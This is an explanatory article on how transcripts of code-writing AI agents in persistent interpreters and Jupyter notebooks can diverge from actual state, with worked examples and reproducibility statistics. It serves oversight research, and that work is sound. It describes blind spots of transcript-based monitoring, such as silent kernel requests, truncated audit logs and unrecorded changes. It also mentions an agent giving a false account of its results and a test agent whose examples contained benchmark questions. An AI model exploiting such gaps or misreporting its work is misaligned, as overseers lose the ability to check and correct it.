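# Why transcripts of agent actions in stateful code environments can mislead human overseers

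## How an agent works in a persistent interpreter and what gets recorded

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Many agents act mainly by writing code, which an interpreter, usually for Python, executes. In many systems the interpreter keeps its variables between actions, so a table that the agent loads in its second step is still in memory at its fortieth. The people and programs that check the agent, its overseers, rarely look at that memory. They read a transcript, which is the ordered record of the agent's messages, code and outputs. The transcript is often enough, but what the interpreter holds in memory can differ from what a reader would infer from the text.

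### One turn of the loop

Much current work on code-writing agents builds on CodeAct, a design proposed in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024). Every action a CodeAct agent takes on its environment is a piece of Python code, and the agent's next observation is the results or errors from running that code.

On each turn, the model receives the conversation so far and writes some free text followed by a block of code. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the block in the interpreter, adds the printed output to the conversation and calls the model again. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such harness in detail. If a reply contains several code blocks, this harness runs only the first and flags that it discarded the rest. It returns errors as ordinary observations, so the agent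 can attempt a repair on the next turn. When the code calls a tool and stores the answer in a variable, the interpreter keeps the answer, but the observation shows it only if the code also prints it. The observation also lists the names of variables, but not their values.

The model does not run commands itself. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for a tool that gives the company's Claude models a command line, describes how Claude replies with a command, and the customer's application runs the command in its own shell session and sends back the output. The requests to the model don't include the session's state, so the agent, much like its overseer, has to infer that state from text.

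### Persistent and stateless interpreters

An interpreter keeps variables in a namespace, a table that maps each name to its value. A persistent interpreter uses one namespace for the whole task. In *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the namespace is a single Python dictionary that the system creates at the agent's first call and reuses for all later code, so variables, imports and function definitions carry over. The system runs each block of code one statement at a time. If the fifth statement crashes, the effects of the first four remain, so a turn that ends in an error message may still have made substantial changes.

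A stateless interpreter starts every action with an empty namespace. May and colleagues give the example of an agent that stores the records of inspected items in a variable called `items`. The agent's next action can use `items` directly if the interpreter is persistent. If it is stateless, the agent has to print the records and copy them back in from the conversation, or fetch them again, which takes extra text and computation.

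"Stateless" describes only the interpreter, though. Files usually survive between calls, and other programs may keep running. *Standard Tools*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, describes a shell session that keeps its working directory and environment variables, and a simpler tool that opens a new shell for each command. Even with the simpler tool, a command that the agent starts in the background keeps running between calls, and the manual recommends running long jobs this way.

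A reader often can't tell from the code alone which kind of interpreter ran it. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documents a hosted service for running Claude's code, in which, for example, each request gets a new container (an isolated environment with its own files) unless the application passes back the identifier of an earlier one. A reused container keeps its files and, in recent versions of the tool, can also keep its Python variables. A container stays available for up to 30 days, so a session can start with files or variables left by a different conversation.

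### Notebooks, kernels and execution counters

Persistent interpreters are older than language-model agents. Data analysts have long used them through computational notebooks, and much of what researchers know about how records stop matching the interpreter's state comes from notebooks. A notebook in Jupyter, the most widely used system, is made up of cells that contain either explanatory text or code. The user runs the code one cell at a time, in any order and as often as they like, and Jupyter shows each cell's output beneath it.

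The code runs in the kernel, a separate process that holds the variables. According to *Architecture*, Jupyter's guide to its own design, the kernel has no access to the notebook document; it receives only the cells of code that the user runs. When two windows connect to the same kernel, they share its variables, so running code in one window can change what a cell in the other prints.

The notebook shows a number, the execution counter, beside each cell that has run. The kernel keeps a single count and raises it with every request it stores in its history. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* shows a notebook with two code cells, numbered 3 and 8. The kernel must have handled six other requests, two before the first cell and four between the two, but the notebook has no other trace of them. Such gaps are a useful warning, but an unbroken sequence doesn't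 prove that nothing else ran. Jupyter's messaging specification lets a program send code with a "silent" flag. The kernel then runs the code but doesn't broadcast its output, add it to the history or raise the counter.

### State, document, transcript and account

Suppose that an agent sends these three lines to a persistent interpreter:

```python
readings = [310, 42, 77]
readings.sort()
largest = readings.pop()
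```

The output is empty. The second line sorts the list in ascending order, and the third removes the last number and stores it under another name. `readings` now holds two numbers, 42 and 77. If the agent's next action prints the average of `readings`, the result is 59.5, but the average of the list shown in the first line is 143.

The environment state is the current state of everything that the agent's actions can change. In this example, `readings` has two entries and `largest` is 310. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) include local files, running processes and the state that outside services hold, such as the contents of a database. The interpreter's variables also belong here, since they are stored in the memory of a running process.

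If the agent or a person is working in a notebook, there is also the notebook document, which contains the current text of the cells and the outputs from each cell's last run. Someone could delete the third line after running it. The document would then show a list of three numbers and a sort, while the kernel still held two numbers. Researchers use the term "hidden state" for interpreter state that the code now visible in the notebook does not account for. Jupyter also doesn't require users to clear old outputs before a new run, so one saved notebook can mix outputs from several runs, as Pimentel and colleagues point out. Jupyter's user documentation calls a notebook "a complete and self-contained record of a computation". That description fits some notebooks, mostly those run once from top to bottom on a fresh kernel, but Jupyter doesn't require users to run them that way.

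Unlike the document, the transcript is not normally edited, so it would keep the deleted line. In the example, it contains three lines of code and an empty output, in the order they occurred, and it would still contain them whatever happened to `readings` afterwards. Evaluators often use "log" more broadly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) counts timestamps, token counts and error codes as part of a log, and notes that some set-ups also log file operations and network requests. How much of the environment an overseer can see depends heavily on which of these extras the harness collects.

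The transcript also includes the agent's own account of its work. After computing the average, the agent might write, "I loaded three readings, and their average is 59.5." This statement is a different sort of evidence from the code and output around it, because it is false and everything else in the transcript is accurate. The model may have lost track without intending to deceive. The same Anthropic guide warns of a similar mistake. When an application gives Claude two separate places to run code, Claude can sometimes "act as if state is shared between these environments".

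### What a reader can work out

A little notation helps to show where information goes missing. Let $s_t$ be the environment state before turn $t$, $c_t$ the code that the agent runs, and $x_t$ whatever comes in from outside while it runs: the time on the clock, random numbers, replies from the network, the doings of other processes. Running the code produces a new state and a result $r_t$, and the harness returns some part of that result, $o_t$:

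$$(s_{t+1},\, r_t) = f(s_t, c_t, x_t), \qquad o_t = g(r_t).$$

The transcript contains $c_t$ and $o_t$ for every turn. It doesn't contain $s_t$, and it contains $x_t$ only if the code printed it.

Developers choose the function $g$, often for reasons unrelated to oversight. In May and colleagues' harness, $g$ drops every value that the code didn't print. Anthropic's guide to its command-line tool suggests cutting long outputs to their first 100 lines before returning them to the model, to save space. The guide's sample code for an audit trail records each command in full but only the first 200 characters of its output, so an overseer who relied on that trail would see less than the agent did.

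A reader who knows the starting state $s_0$, has all the code, and can be sure that nothing came in from outside can calculate each later state in turn, even if the agent printed nothing. The three-line example meets these conditions. In practice, each of them can fail. The starting state is uncertain if the session began in a reused container, and outside inputs are routine in any task that involves live data.

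A record can reasonably be called faithful if a reader can work out from it the state that matters for the question at hand. It doesn't need to include every byte of memory. One test is whether two runs could leave identical records but end in states that differ in a way that matters for that question. If they could, the record is not faithful for that purpose, however long it is.

A reader of a transcript can miss two kinds of state change. An untraced change is one the reader could work out from the record but doesn't. In the example, `pop` shortens `readings`, and a reader who skims past that call will be wrong about what `readings` holds, even though the transcript contains everything needed to work it out. An unrecorded change is one that no reader could work out, because the necessary information never entered the record. If the first line of the example instead fetched the readings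 from a live sensor, the output would still be empty, but even a perfect reader couldn't say what `readings` holds.

Which kind a change is can depend on small details. If the code draws a random number from a generator after setting its seed (the starting value that fixes the whole sequence) to 7, a reader with the same software can reproduce the draw, so the change is at worst untraced. Without a fixed seed, the number is unrecorded unless the code prints it. Later output can also fill a gap. In one of Anthropic's examples for its hosted service, Claude saves a random number to a file in one request, then reads the file and squares the number in the next. If the first command prints nothing, the number exists only inside the container until the second request. Once the square appears in the output, a reader can work out the number, assuming it was positive.

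Reading the transcript more closely, or using a tool that recomputes the variables, can reveal an untraced change. Unrecorded changes will still be missed unless the harness captures more when they happen.

### Who relies on transcripts

Human reviewers read transcripts to find out how an agent reached its result and whether it did anything that the result doesn't show. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass-or-fail score isn't enough to answer these questions. An agent that fails a coding task because of a syntax error gets the same score as one that fails because it deleted a branch of the project's code, and only the log shows the difference. Runs vary from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps, and one cybersecurity evaluation that Dubois and colleagues describe allowed up to 2.5 million tokens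 (word fragments) per attempt. At that length, reviewers will fail to trace many changes, even in a technically accurate record.

Evaluators leave much of the reading of transcripts to programs. Some search for fixed phrases, while others are language models that grade a transcript against written criteria, either during the run or afterwards. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, used Docent, a language-model tool, to flag particular behaviours in agent logs, and its researchers then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. One test agent's worked examples included actual benchmark questions, which the team noticed only through log analysis, after it had finished evaluating that agent. Hand-checking flagged logs can reveal false alarms, but not problems the grader missed.

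Incident investigators care most about the cases a grader misses. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching a coding agent's logs for deleted databases. Such deletions are rare enough that a person can easily check each suspected case, so the search should above all avoid missing any. If a deletion can be inferred from the log, an investigator can catch it by widening the search terms or reading more of the log. But a wider search will not find a deletion that happened inside a script whose text and output the harness never captured.

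## How the visible code and the interpreter's state come apart

The visible code can stop matching the interpreter's state even if no one runs a hidden script. In a notebook, a user who reruns a cell, corrects a number or deletes a line can leave the kernel with values that the remaining code would never produce. This happens because the interpreter keeps its variables between runs, and many agents use the same kind of interpreter.

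### Cells that someone reran, edited or deleted

Pimentel and colleagues illustrate three kinds of hidden state with a variable called `co`. Start with three cells that set `co` to zero, add one to it and display it. A single run from top to bottom displays 1. If the user runs the middle cell twice before displaying the result, the notebook looks like this, with each cell's execution counter in the comment beside it:

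```python
co = 0      # [1]
co += 1     # [3]
co          # [4]  displays 2
```

The visible code adds one only once, yet the result is 2. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (Siddik, Li and Bezemer, 2025) points out that the counter beside a cell shows only its most recent run. The middle cell's counter was 2 after its first run and 3 after its second, so the missing counter value 2 is the only trace of the extra run.

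Now suppose that the user runs the middle cell once, changes it to add two, and doesn't run it again:

```python
co = 0      # [1]
co += 2     # [2]
co          # [3]  displays 1
```

The counters match those of a clean run. A reader can catch the problem here by doing the sum, but few readers could work out the correct result of a cell that trains a model or filters a million rows.

Finally, the user might run the original middle cell and then delete it:

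```python
co = 0      # [1]
co          # [3]  displays 1
```

Rerunning or deleting a cell leaves a gap in the notebook's execution counters, but editing one does not. Pimentel and colleagues treat a gap as a sign that a notebook is susceptible to hidden state, not proof of it, because the missing run may have only printed a value.

Besides silent requests, an unbroken sequence of cell numbers can hide a deleted cell or a kernel restart. If the deleted cell was the last one to run, deleting it leaves no gap in the numbers. Restarting the kernel sets the count back to one. If someone restarts the kernel of a notebook numbered 1, 2, 3 and runs only the first cell, the numbers stay the same, but the kernel has lost every variable that the other two cells created.

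Since version 4.3, JupyterLab, a notebook editor from Jupyter's developers, has had an optional overview strip that can give an orange background to any cell the user has changed since its last run. The editor detects changes by comparing the cell with a copy of the code that ran. A change to the editor's source code on GitHub makes it use a cell's current text as that copy when someone opens a saved notebook, if the cell has a saved execution counter. If a user edits a cell after running it, then saves and closes the notebook, the cell will therefore be unmarked when anyone reopens the file, including a colleague who receives it.

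Edits can also mislead the person who made them. In *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks*, Huang, Ravi and colleagues (2025) watched 20 people, most of them doctoral students, work in notebooks. One student edited a cell to load a shortened version of her data so she could explore faster, but forgot to rerun the cell. Believing she had loaded the shortened files, she lost time waiting for runs on the full ones and had an extra bug to solve.

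### Cells run out of order

In this notebook, the user ran the bottom cell before the middle one:

```python
rate = 0.2            # [1]
print(1000 * rate)    # [3]  prints 100.0
rate = 0.1            # [2]
```

Someone reading down the page would expect 200. The counters reveal this mismatch, since 3 comes before 2. If the top cell were missing, no top-to-bottom run could produce the output shown, because `rate` would be undefined when the calculation ran.

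Running cells out of order is harmless when they don't depend on each other, and users have good reasons to do it. One participant in Huang and colleagues' study had a dataset that took two to three minutes to load, and he liked loading it once and then running his computations as often as he needed. Problems start when a user changes an early cell and has to decide which later cells to rerun.

*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, based on a real research project. Health policy researchers load a table of people's medical spending, income, age and state of residence. They compute the correlation between age and spending, compare spending in Texas and New York with a statistical test, and plot a histogram of incomes. The test shows no significant difference between the two states (p = 0.097). But the histogram has a suspicious spike at zero, so the researchers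 edit the loading cell to drop people with no income and run it again. They rerun the correlation and the histogram but overlook the test.

The notebook now combines results from two versions of the data, and the test's output isn't marked as out of date. The researchers later change the filter to keep only people with no income and again rerun only some cells, so the outputs can reflect three versions. When they run everything from the top, the test shows a significant difference between the states. They have to check every cell to know which of their earlier conclusions still hold.

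A careful reader could spot the test that was not rerun, because its execution counter is lower than that of the loading cell above it. But rerunning any early cell without changing anything produces the same pattern, so the reader would have to check many false alarms.

At the end of each session, Huang and colleagues asked participants to rerun their notebooks in order. Two participants could not reproduce their earlier work. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, but these two had written the code themselves, some of it within the previous hour or so, and had the live kernel in front of them.

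### Output consistency

Freund and colleagues give a precise definition of what goes wrong in these examples. They describe a notebook as a sequence of cells with code $C_1, \dots, C_n$ and recorded outputs $O_1, \dots, O_n$, together with a store $\Sigma$, which maps each variable to its current value. The store is the interpreter's part of the environment state. They write

$$C_i;\ \Sigma_{i-1} \Downarrow O_i \cdot \Sigma_i$$

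to mean that running the code $C_i$ with the variables in $\Sigma_{i-1}$ can produce the output $O_i$ and leave the variables as in $\Sigma_i$. A notebook is output consistent if there are stores $\Sigma_1, \dots, \Sigma_n$ that make this true for every cell from the first to the last, starting from an empty store $\Sigma_0 = \emptyset$. In words, some top-to-bottom run of the current code from an empty start gives exactly the recorded outputs.

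All three versions of the `co` notebook fail this test. Their visible code would display 1, 2 and 0, but the recorded outputs are 2, 1 and 1.

The word "some" matters because code can involve chance. If a cell simulates a die roll and its recorded output is 4, the notebook can be output consistent because a fresh run could give a 4, even though it would give a different number five times out of six.

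The definition also puts no condition on $\Sigma$, the variables that the kernel holds now. Consider this notebook, whose user ran the last cell twice:

```python
x = 5        # [1]
print(x)     # [2]  prints 5
x = x + 1    # [4]
```

A fresh run prints 5, so the notebook is output consistent. But that run leaves `x` at 6, while in the user's kernel `x` is 7.

It makes sense to leave the final variables out, because a rule that required them to be identical would reject notebooks whose every output is correct. Almost any working session produces leftovers, such as a temporary variable from a cell the user has since deleted, and most of them don't affect the results. But leftovers can affect what the user does next. One participant in Huang and colleagues' study copied code within his notebook and forgot to update a variable, which still had a value from its earlier use. He noticed the mistake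 in a plot and fixed it, but later he made the same mistake again and didn't notice.

*When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?* (2025) sets a stricter standard, for notebook systems that automatically rerun the cells an edit affects. The entire environment state must be identical to what running the whole notebook in a fresh environment would leave. This standard suits an overseer who wants to know what an agent left behind. Suppose a cell empties a table, prints nothing, and is then removed from the notebook. If no later cell displays the table, the notebook can still be output consistent, although the table in the kernel is empty.

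### Changes made in place

In Python, assigning an existing object to a second name doesn't copy the object. Both names then refer to the same thing, and a change made through one name is visible through the other:

```python
raw = [12, 15, 9]    # [1]
clean = raw          # [2]
clean.remove(9)      # [3]
```

After these cells, `raw` contains only 12 and 15, but no line changes it by name, so a reader could wrongly assume that it still holds the original data. This is an untraced change rather than hidden state, because each cell ran once and in order, the notebook is output consistent, and the visible code fully explains the state.

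Tracing such a change can require information that the code doesn't contain. Suppose the last cell were `clean += extra`. If `clean` is a list, Python extends the shared list and `raw` changes too. If it is a tuple, a sequence that Python can't modify, Python builds a new one for `clean` and leaves `raw` unchanged. The reader may not know the type if the data come from a file or a library function. Even people watching the live kernel lose track. One participant in Huang and colleagues' study became unsure which lines would alter the structure of his table and reran everything from the top to find out.

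The opposite mistake is to expect a change to spread when it doesn't. Macke, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions*, describe a user who defines a function, collects it in a dictionary with another function, and applies both to two tables. The user then finds an error in the function, corrects its cell and reruns it. A smaller version goes like this:

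```python
def spread(v): return max(v)          # [1]
tools = {"spread": spread}            # [2]
print(tools["spread"]([2, 9]))        # [3]  prints 9
```

The user corrects the function to return `max(v) - min(v)`, then reruns its cell and the last one. Running the visible code in order would print 7, but the notebook prints 9 again. Rerunning the definition assigned the name `spread` to a new function, but the dictionary still refers to the old one. The user has to rerun the middle cell before the correction takes effect.

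In-place changes do the most damage when they combine with reruns, because the change builds on its own earlier result. Freund and colleagues give the example of a calibration in which the user first multiplies a sensor's signal by 1.8 and later revises the factor to 1.85. Take a signal with a single reading of 12:

```python
signal = np.array([12.0])    # [1]
signal *= 1.8                # [2]
plot(signal)                 # [3]  draws 21.6
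```

The second cell overwrites the reading with 12 × 1.8 = 21.6. The user then edits the factor to 1.85 and reruns that cell, which becomes number 4. Because the kernel already held 21.6 instead of 12, the cell computes 21.6 × 1.85 = 39.96. The plot still shows the reading as 21.6, the kernel now holds 39.96, and the visible code implies 12 × 1.85 = 22.2.

The plot is out of date, so the user would naturally rerun the plotting cell. That replaces 21.6 with 39.96, which is even further from the correct value of 22.2. The plotting cell only reads `signal`, so running it again will still draw 39.96. Rerunning the calibration cell as a precaution raises the reading to about 73.9. To get 22.2, the user has to rerun the first cell to reload the original reading, then run the calibration and plotting cells once each.

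The final counters might be 1, 4 and 5. The gap shows that the kernel handled two other requests after the first cell, but the counters would be the same if those were two throwaway cells that printed the date. In that case the calibration would have run only once, and the plot would correctly show 22.2. A reader can tell the two histories apart here by checking the arithmetic, but with a file of several thousand readings, an incorrect plot might look reasonable.

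Deleting a cell doesn't undo its changes either. In another example from Freund and colleagues, a table column starts as 0 and 1. One cell changes the first entry to 99, and another changes the second to 88. If the user deletes the second cell and prints the column again, the result is still 99 and 88, although the remaining code would give 99 and 1 on a fresh run. Rerunning the cell that sets the 99 doesn't change the 88.

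### Cells that fail partway

In a notebook too, statements that ran before an error keep their effects. The second cell here fails because its last line tries to join text to a number:

```python
stock = {"bolts": 100}           # [1]

stock["bolts"] -= 30             # [2]
print("left: " + stock["bolts"]) #      TypeError
```

By then the cell has already subtracted 30 bolts, leaving 70. The user corrects the last line to `print("left: " + str(stock["bolts"]))` and reruns the cell, which subtracts another 30 and prints "left: 40". The new output replaces the error message, so the finished notebook shows 30 subtracted from 100, a result of 40, and execution counters of 1 and 3.

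*Runtime-Augmented LLMs for Crash Detection and Diagnosis in ML Notebooks* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) calls this kernel state corruption and illustrates it with a small neural network. One cell trains the network for a step and then tests it on new data. The training succeeds, but the test fails because each row of the new data has 10 numbers and the network takes 20. The training step has already changed the network's weights, and a measure of the overall size of the first layer's weights has risen from 4.14 to 5.15. A developer who fixes the test data and reruns the cell trains the network a second time, starting from the changed weights. Jupyter has no built-in way to save and restore the kernel's state, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the developer has to restart the kernel and rerun all the earlier cells to be sure of a correct state.

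The type of error affects how well a reader can tell which parts of a cell ran. Python checks the syntax of a whole cell before running any of it, so if the last line is missing a bracket, none of the cell runs. If the error occurs during the run, the message normally identifies the line that failed, and a reader can infer that the statements before it took effect. If that line is inside a loop, though, the message doesn't show how many iterations had already finished.

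A loop caught out one of the scientists in Huang and colleagues' study. She meant to update a table row by row but left out the row index, so each pass rewrote the entire column. This code has the same fault:

```python
t = pd.DataFrame({"d": ["2024-01-03", "2025-02-11"]})   # [1]

for i in range(len(t)):                                 # [2]
    t["d"] = t["d"].str[:4].astype(int)
```

The first pass turns both dates into whole numbers, 2024 and 2025. The second pass fails when it tries to take the first four characters of each entry, because the entries are no longer text. If the user reruns the cell, it fails on the first pass, because the column already contains numbers. The scientist saw the failure move in the same way when she reran her loop to reproduce the error. After 15 minutes she asked the interviewer for help and learned that she had to reload the table before a corrected loop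 could work. If she had run a script, every attempt would have started from fresh data and failed at the same point.

Wang and colleagues also cite a figure for how widespread the risk is: about 74% of notebooks contain cells that can leave a kernel corrupted. They take it from Freund and colleagues, who weren't counting crashes. Freund and colleagues collected 61 popular notebooks from competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website, and ran each from top to bottom. They counted the notebooks with at least one cell that broke their conditions for safe reruns. Roughly, a cell must not change anything that it, or a cell above it, has read. The current version of their paper reports 48 such notebooks, or 79%. (Forty-five would make 74%, so the lower figure may come from an earlier version.)

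Only notebooks that ran without errors were included in the sample, so none of the cells counted in the 74% figure had crashed. The figure is better evidence about cells that are unsafe to run twice than about crashes. When Freund and colleagues reran the flagged cells, at least 62% broke output consistency, and another 21% changed the state without any visible sign. Such a cell is more dangerous if it crashes, because the usual response is to fix it and run it again. But 74% is not an estimate of how many notebooks have a corrupted kernel, and the popular competition entries in the sample may not resemble notebooks in general.

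### What the execution counters reveal

The table uses the values from the examples above. The third column gives the kernel's actual state, and the last column applies to a reader who has only the saved notebook.

| Mechanism | What the visible code implies | Actual state | Do the counters reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell run twice | `co` is 1 | `co` is 2 | A gap shows that something else ran, but not what |
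| Cell edited and not rerun | `co` is 2 | `co` is 1 | No |
| Cell deleted after running | `co` is 0 | `co` is 1 | A gap, unless the deleted cell was the last to run |
| Cells run out of order | `rate` is 0.2 during the calculation | `rate` was 0.1 during the calculation | Yes, the numbers are out of sequence |
| Shared list changed through another name | `raw` has two entries, but a reader may expect three | `raw` has two entries | No |
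| In-place change edited and rerun | The reading is 22.2 | The reading is 39.96 | A gap, which harmless runs could also leave |
| Cell failed partway, then fixed and rerun | 70 bolts remain | 40 bolts remain | A gap, but no sign of the error |

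## What happened when researchers re-ran public notebooks

The worked examples show that a notebook's outputs can stop matching its code, but not how often this happens. Researchers have tested this on a large scale by re-running notebooks published on GitHub and comparing the new outputs with the saved ones. Only 4% to 15% of the notebooks they tried gave the same results, but most of the others never finished running. Among the notebooks that did finish, the match rate depends heavily on what counts as "the same".

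### The 2019 experiment

Pimentel and colleagues collected about 1.45 million notebooks from GitHub repositories (project folders) created between January 2013 and April 2018. After removing duplicates and unusable files, they had 1,159,166 left. Of these, they tried to run only the 863,878 Python notebooks whose saved execution counters gave a single clear order, with no number appearing twice and no cell still marked as running.

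About 13% of executed notebooks had no clear execution order. A repeated execution number can mean that a notebook mixes outputs from two sessions, so excluding these notebooks probably removed some whose outputs no single run could produce.

For each remaining notebook, the team set up the version of Python specified in the file. If the repository listed the packages its code needed, they installed those. Otherwise they used Anaconda, a bundle of more than 100 scientific packages. They then ran the cells, stopped at the first error or after five minutes, and compared the outputs with the saved ones character by character.

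Package installation failed for 75,059 notebooks, and another 32 files were corrupted. Of the 788,781 that the team could start, 570,476 stopped with an error, 9,982 hit the time limit and 208,323 finished, which is 24.11% of the original 863,878. Among the finished notebooks, 173,487 gave different results. The other 34,836 gave the same results, and they make up the 4.03% of the original set that people usually quote from this study.

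The time limit hardly affects these figures. If every notebook that hit it had finished, the share of finished runs would have risen only to about 25.3%. The order of the cells and the method of comparison matter more.

Pimentel and colleagues ran the cells in the order of their counters and skipped any without one. Freund and colleagues instead define output consistency by a run from top to bottom. In the earlier example, where a user ran the bottom cell before the middle one, the saved output was 100.0. Running the cells in counter order gives 100.0 again, so the notebook passes the first test, although running it from top to bottom would print 200. The 4.03% is therefore not the share of notebooks that are output consistent.

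Counter order can't fully reconstruct the original session either, because a cell shows only the number of its last run. If a user ran the middle `co` cell twice, a re-run executes it once and displays 1 instead of 2. If a user runs a set-up cell first and again at the end of the session, it gets the highest number in the notebook. A re-run in counter order then executes it last, and every cell that depends on it fails, even though the notebook might run perfectly from top to bottom.

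The character-by-character comparison also counted differences that don't affect a notebook's answers, so 4.03% is too low an estimate of how many notebooks still give the same answers. For example, Jupyter labels some outputs with the cell's counter. If a notebook's cells are numbered 1, 2 and 4, a fresh run numbers them 1, 2 and 3, and the comparison counted the new label on the last output as a different result even if the value beneath it was identical. It did the same if a cell printed the current date, or an object's memory address, which changes with every run.

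### Five ways to run the same collection

The team addressed these problems in a larger follow-up in 2021, which compared five ways of running the notebooks. The first was the 2019 experiment, in which all the notebooks shared one operating system and could interfere with each other. The other four ran each notebook in its own container, with its cells run either in counter order or from top to bottom. Two of these used containers with the standard Anaconda packages and ran only notebooks whose repositories didn't list any packages. The other two used containers in which the team had tried to install every package that any notebook in the collection imported.

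In the table, "strict" is the character-by-character comparison and "loosest" is the most forgiving one the team tried. The last two columns are calculated from the team's counts.

| Packages and cell order | Runs attempted | Finished | Matched, strict | Matched, loosest | Different among finished, strict | Different among finished, loosest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared system, counter order | 697,398 | 26.09% | 4.90% | not tried | 81% | not tried |
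| Anaconda, counter order | 590,354 | 23.24% | 5.07% | 10.88% | 78% | 53% |
| Anaconda, top to bottom | 590,358 | 25.84% | 5.68% | 13.00% | 78% | 50% |
| Many packages, counter order | 672,232 | 22.57% | 8.68% | 14.40% | 62% | 36% |
| Many packages, top to bottom | 672,235 | 25.43% | 8.76% | 15.04% | 66% | 41% |

The first row has a match rate of 4.90%, although the 2019 figure for the same experiment was 4.03%. One reason for the difference is that the 2019 denominator includes notebooks whose packages failed to install, and the 2021 denominator doesn't. Excluding those notebooks from the 2019 data gives 34,836 matches out of 788,781, or 4.4%.

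The collection had also shrunk because some repositories had disappeared from GitHub by July 2020. Removing them cut the number of finished runs by 13% but matches by only 2%. Either the lost notebooks had matched much less often than average, or the team had recounted the matches.

The share of runs that finished was almost the same in all five modes. Installing many more packages did not help overall, because it replaced errors about missing packages with errors about incompatible versions. In both kinds of container, running cells from top to bottom worked slightly better than running them in the order of their execution counters, as one would expect if users often rerun their set-up cells.

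### Normalising the outputs

The match rates changed much more, largely because the team normalised the outputs in the four container modes, rewriting both the saved and the new output in a standard form before comparing them. In 13 cumulative steps, they removed the counters, joined up printed text that different versions of Jupyter split differently, sorted the contents of unordered collections, and deleted warnings about outdated functions. They also replaced every date, time and memory address with a fixed value, cut numbers off at the second decimal place and, in the final step, deleted all images.

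In the mode that used many packages and ran cells from top to bottom, 58,910 notebooks matched under the strict comparison. Removing the counters raised this to 71,873, so nearly 13,000 notebooks had failed only because their counters differed. Ten further steps brought the total to 82,370, and deleting the images brought it to 101,078.

The steps for white space, decimals, dates, times and memory addresses together added 1,346 matches in one mode and none in the other three. That is suspiciously few with hundreds of thousands of notebooks in each mode, and it may mean that the team didn't apply these steps everywhere.

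Unlike removing a counter, other steps can hide a changed result. If a statistical test gives p = 0.001 in the saved notebook and p = 0.009 in the new run, truncating both to two decimal places makes them both 0.00.

Deleting images is the most serious case. About half of the executed notebooks contained an image. Plots are hard to compare automatically, since a new version of a plotting package can change the fonts or colours without changing the data. But if the comparison ignores images, a notebook whose only output is a plot will count as a match no matter what the plot shows. The loosest comparison would count the notebook in the earlier calibration example as a match, even though rerunning a cell left its plot showing a reading of 39.96 when the visible code implied 22.2.

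The 18,708 notebooks that matched only after the team deleted the images therefore include an unknown number of false matches. In this mode, the match rate is 12.25% if every changed image counts as a real difference and 15.04% if none does. Someone who carefully compared each pair of images would probably get a figure in between.

The comparison could also be too harsh. The team stopped each run at its first error and counted the notebook as not reproduced. But about 11% of the notebooks already had an error in their saved outputs, and some of these may have run exactly as they did the first time, such as a tutorial that demonstrates an error on purpose.

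### Popular notebooks

If the low rates came mainly from abandoned experiments, notebooks that other people use should do much better. The team tested this with 38,063 notebooks from the most popular repositories. They measured popularity by combining stars, which users give to projects they like, with forks, which are copies users make to work on.

These notebooks did better, but most still failed. Depending on the mode, between 31.84% and 36.27% finished, and between 10.96% and 21.32% produced matching results. Under the strict comparison in the original set-up, 69% of the finished notebooks gave different results, compared with 81% for the whole collection. However, the scores are for whole repositories, so a popular software tool's repository may include an example notebook that hardly anyone has opened.

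### Notebooks behind biomedical papers

Published research is a tougher test of whether careful authors produce notebooks that re-run. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for papers that mentioned both GitHub and Jupyter or a related term. The papers linked to 5,240 repositories, of which 2,660 contained at least one notebook. They did this in February 2021 and again, with a much larger set of papers, in March 2023.

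| Stage | 2021 run | 2023 run |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks found | 9,625 | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 8,160 | 22,578 |
| Selected for a re-run | 4,169 | 15,817 |
| Packages installed successfully | 2,684 | 10,388 |
| Finished without an error | 396 | 1,203 |
| Gave identical results | 245 | 879 |
| Gave different results | 151 | 324 |

The success rate in 2023 depends on which notebooks are included in the total. The 879 notebooks with identical results are 3.2% of all those found, 5.6% of those selected for a re-run and 8.5% of the 10,388 whose packages installed. Of those 10,388, 9,100 stopped with an error, 1,203 finished and 85 did neither. Some of the 85 may be notebooks that the researchers had to exclude because they kept producing network errors for days despite a time limit.

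Samuel and Mietchen's abstract describes all 15,817 selected notebooks as declaring the packages they needed. That can't be right, because only 11,818 notebooks in the collection came from repositories that declared any. At least 3,999 of the selected notebooks must have run on the default Anaconda packages, in versions their authors may never have used. This also affects the results. Only one of the 324 notebooks with different results came from a repository with a standard requirements file, compared with 353 of the 879 with identical results.

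The method was otherwise close to that of Pimentel and colleagues, whose code Samuel and Mietchen adapted. They changed it to run every code cell once, from top to bottom, and replaced the text comparison with nbdime, a Jupyter tool for finding differences between notebooks.

### Notebooks that ran but gave different results

A notebook that stops because a package is missing reveals little about whether its saved outputs ever matched its code. For that question, the more telling figure is the share of finished notebooks whose results differed. If $I$ notebooks finish with identical results and $D$ finish with different ones, the share is

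$$\frac{D}{I + D}.$$

For the 2019 experiment this is 173,487 out of 208,323, or about 83%. For the biomedical notebooks it is 324 out of 1,203, or about 27%. (In the smaller 2021 run it was 38%, and Samuel and Mietchen take the fall as a sign that newer notebooks are more likely to give identical results.)

The two experiments differed in the age of the code, the order of the cells, the packages and the comparison tool, so the threefold difference in their results does not show that biomedical researchers keep tidier notebooks. The 2021 follow-up isolates the effect of the comparison, because each row of its table shows the same finished runs compared under two rules. In the Anaconda containers with top-to-bottom order, the share with different results was 78% under the strict rule and 50% under the loosest.

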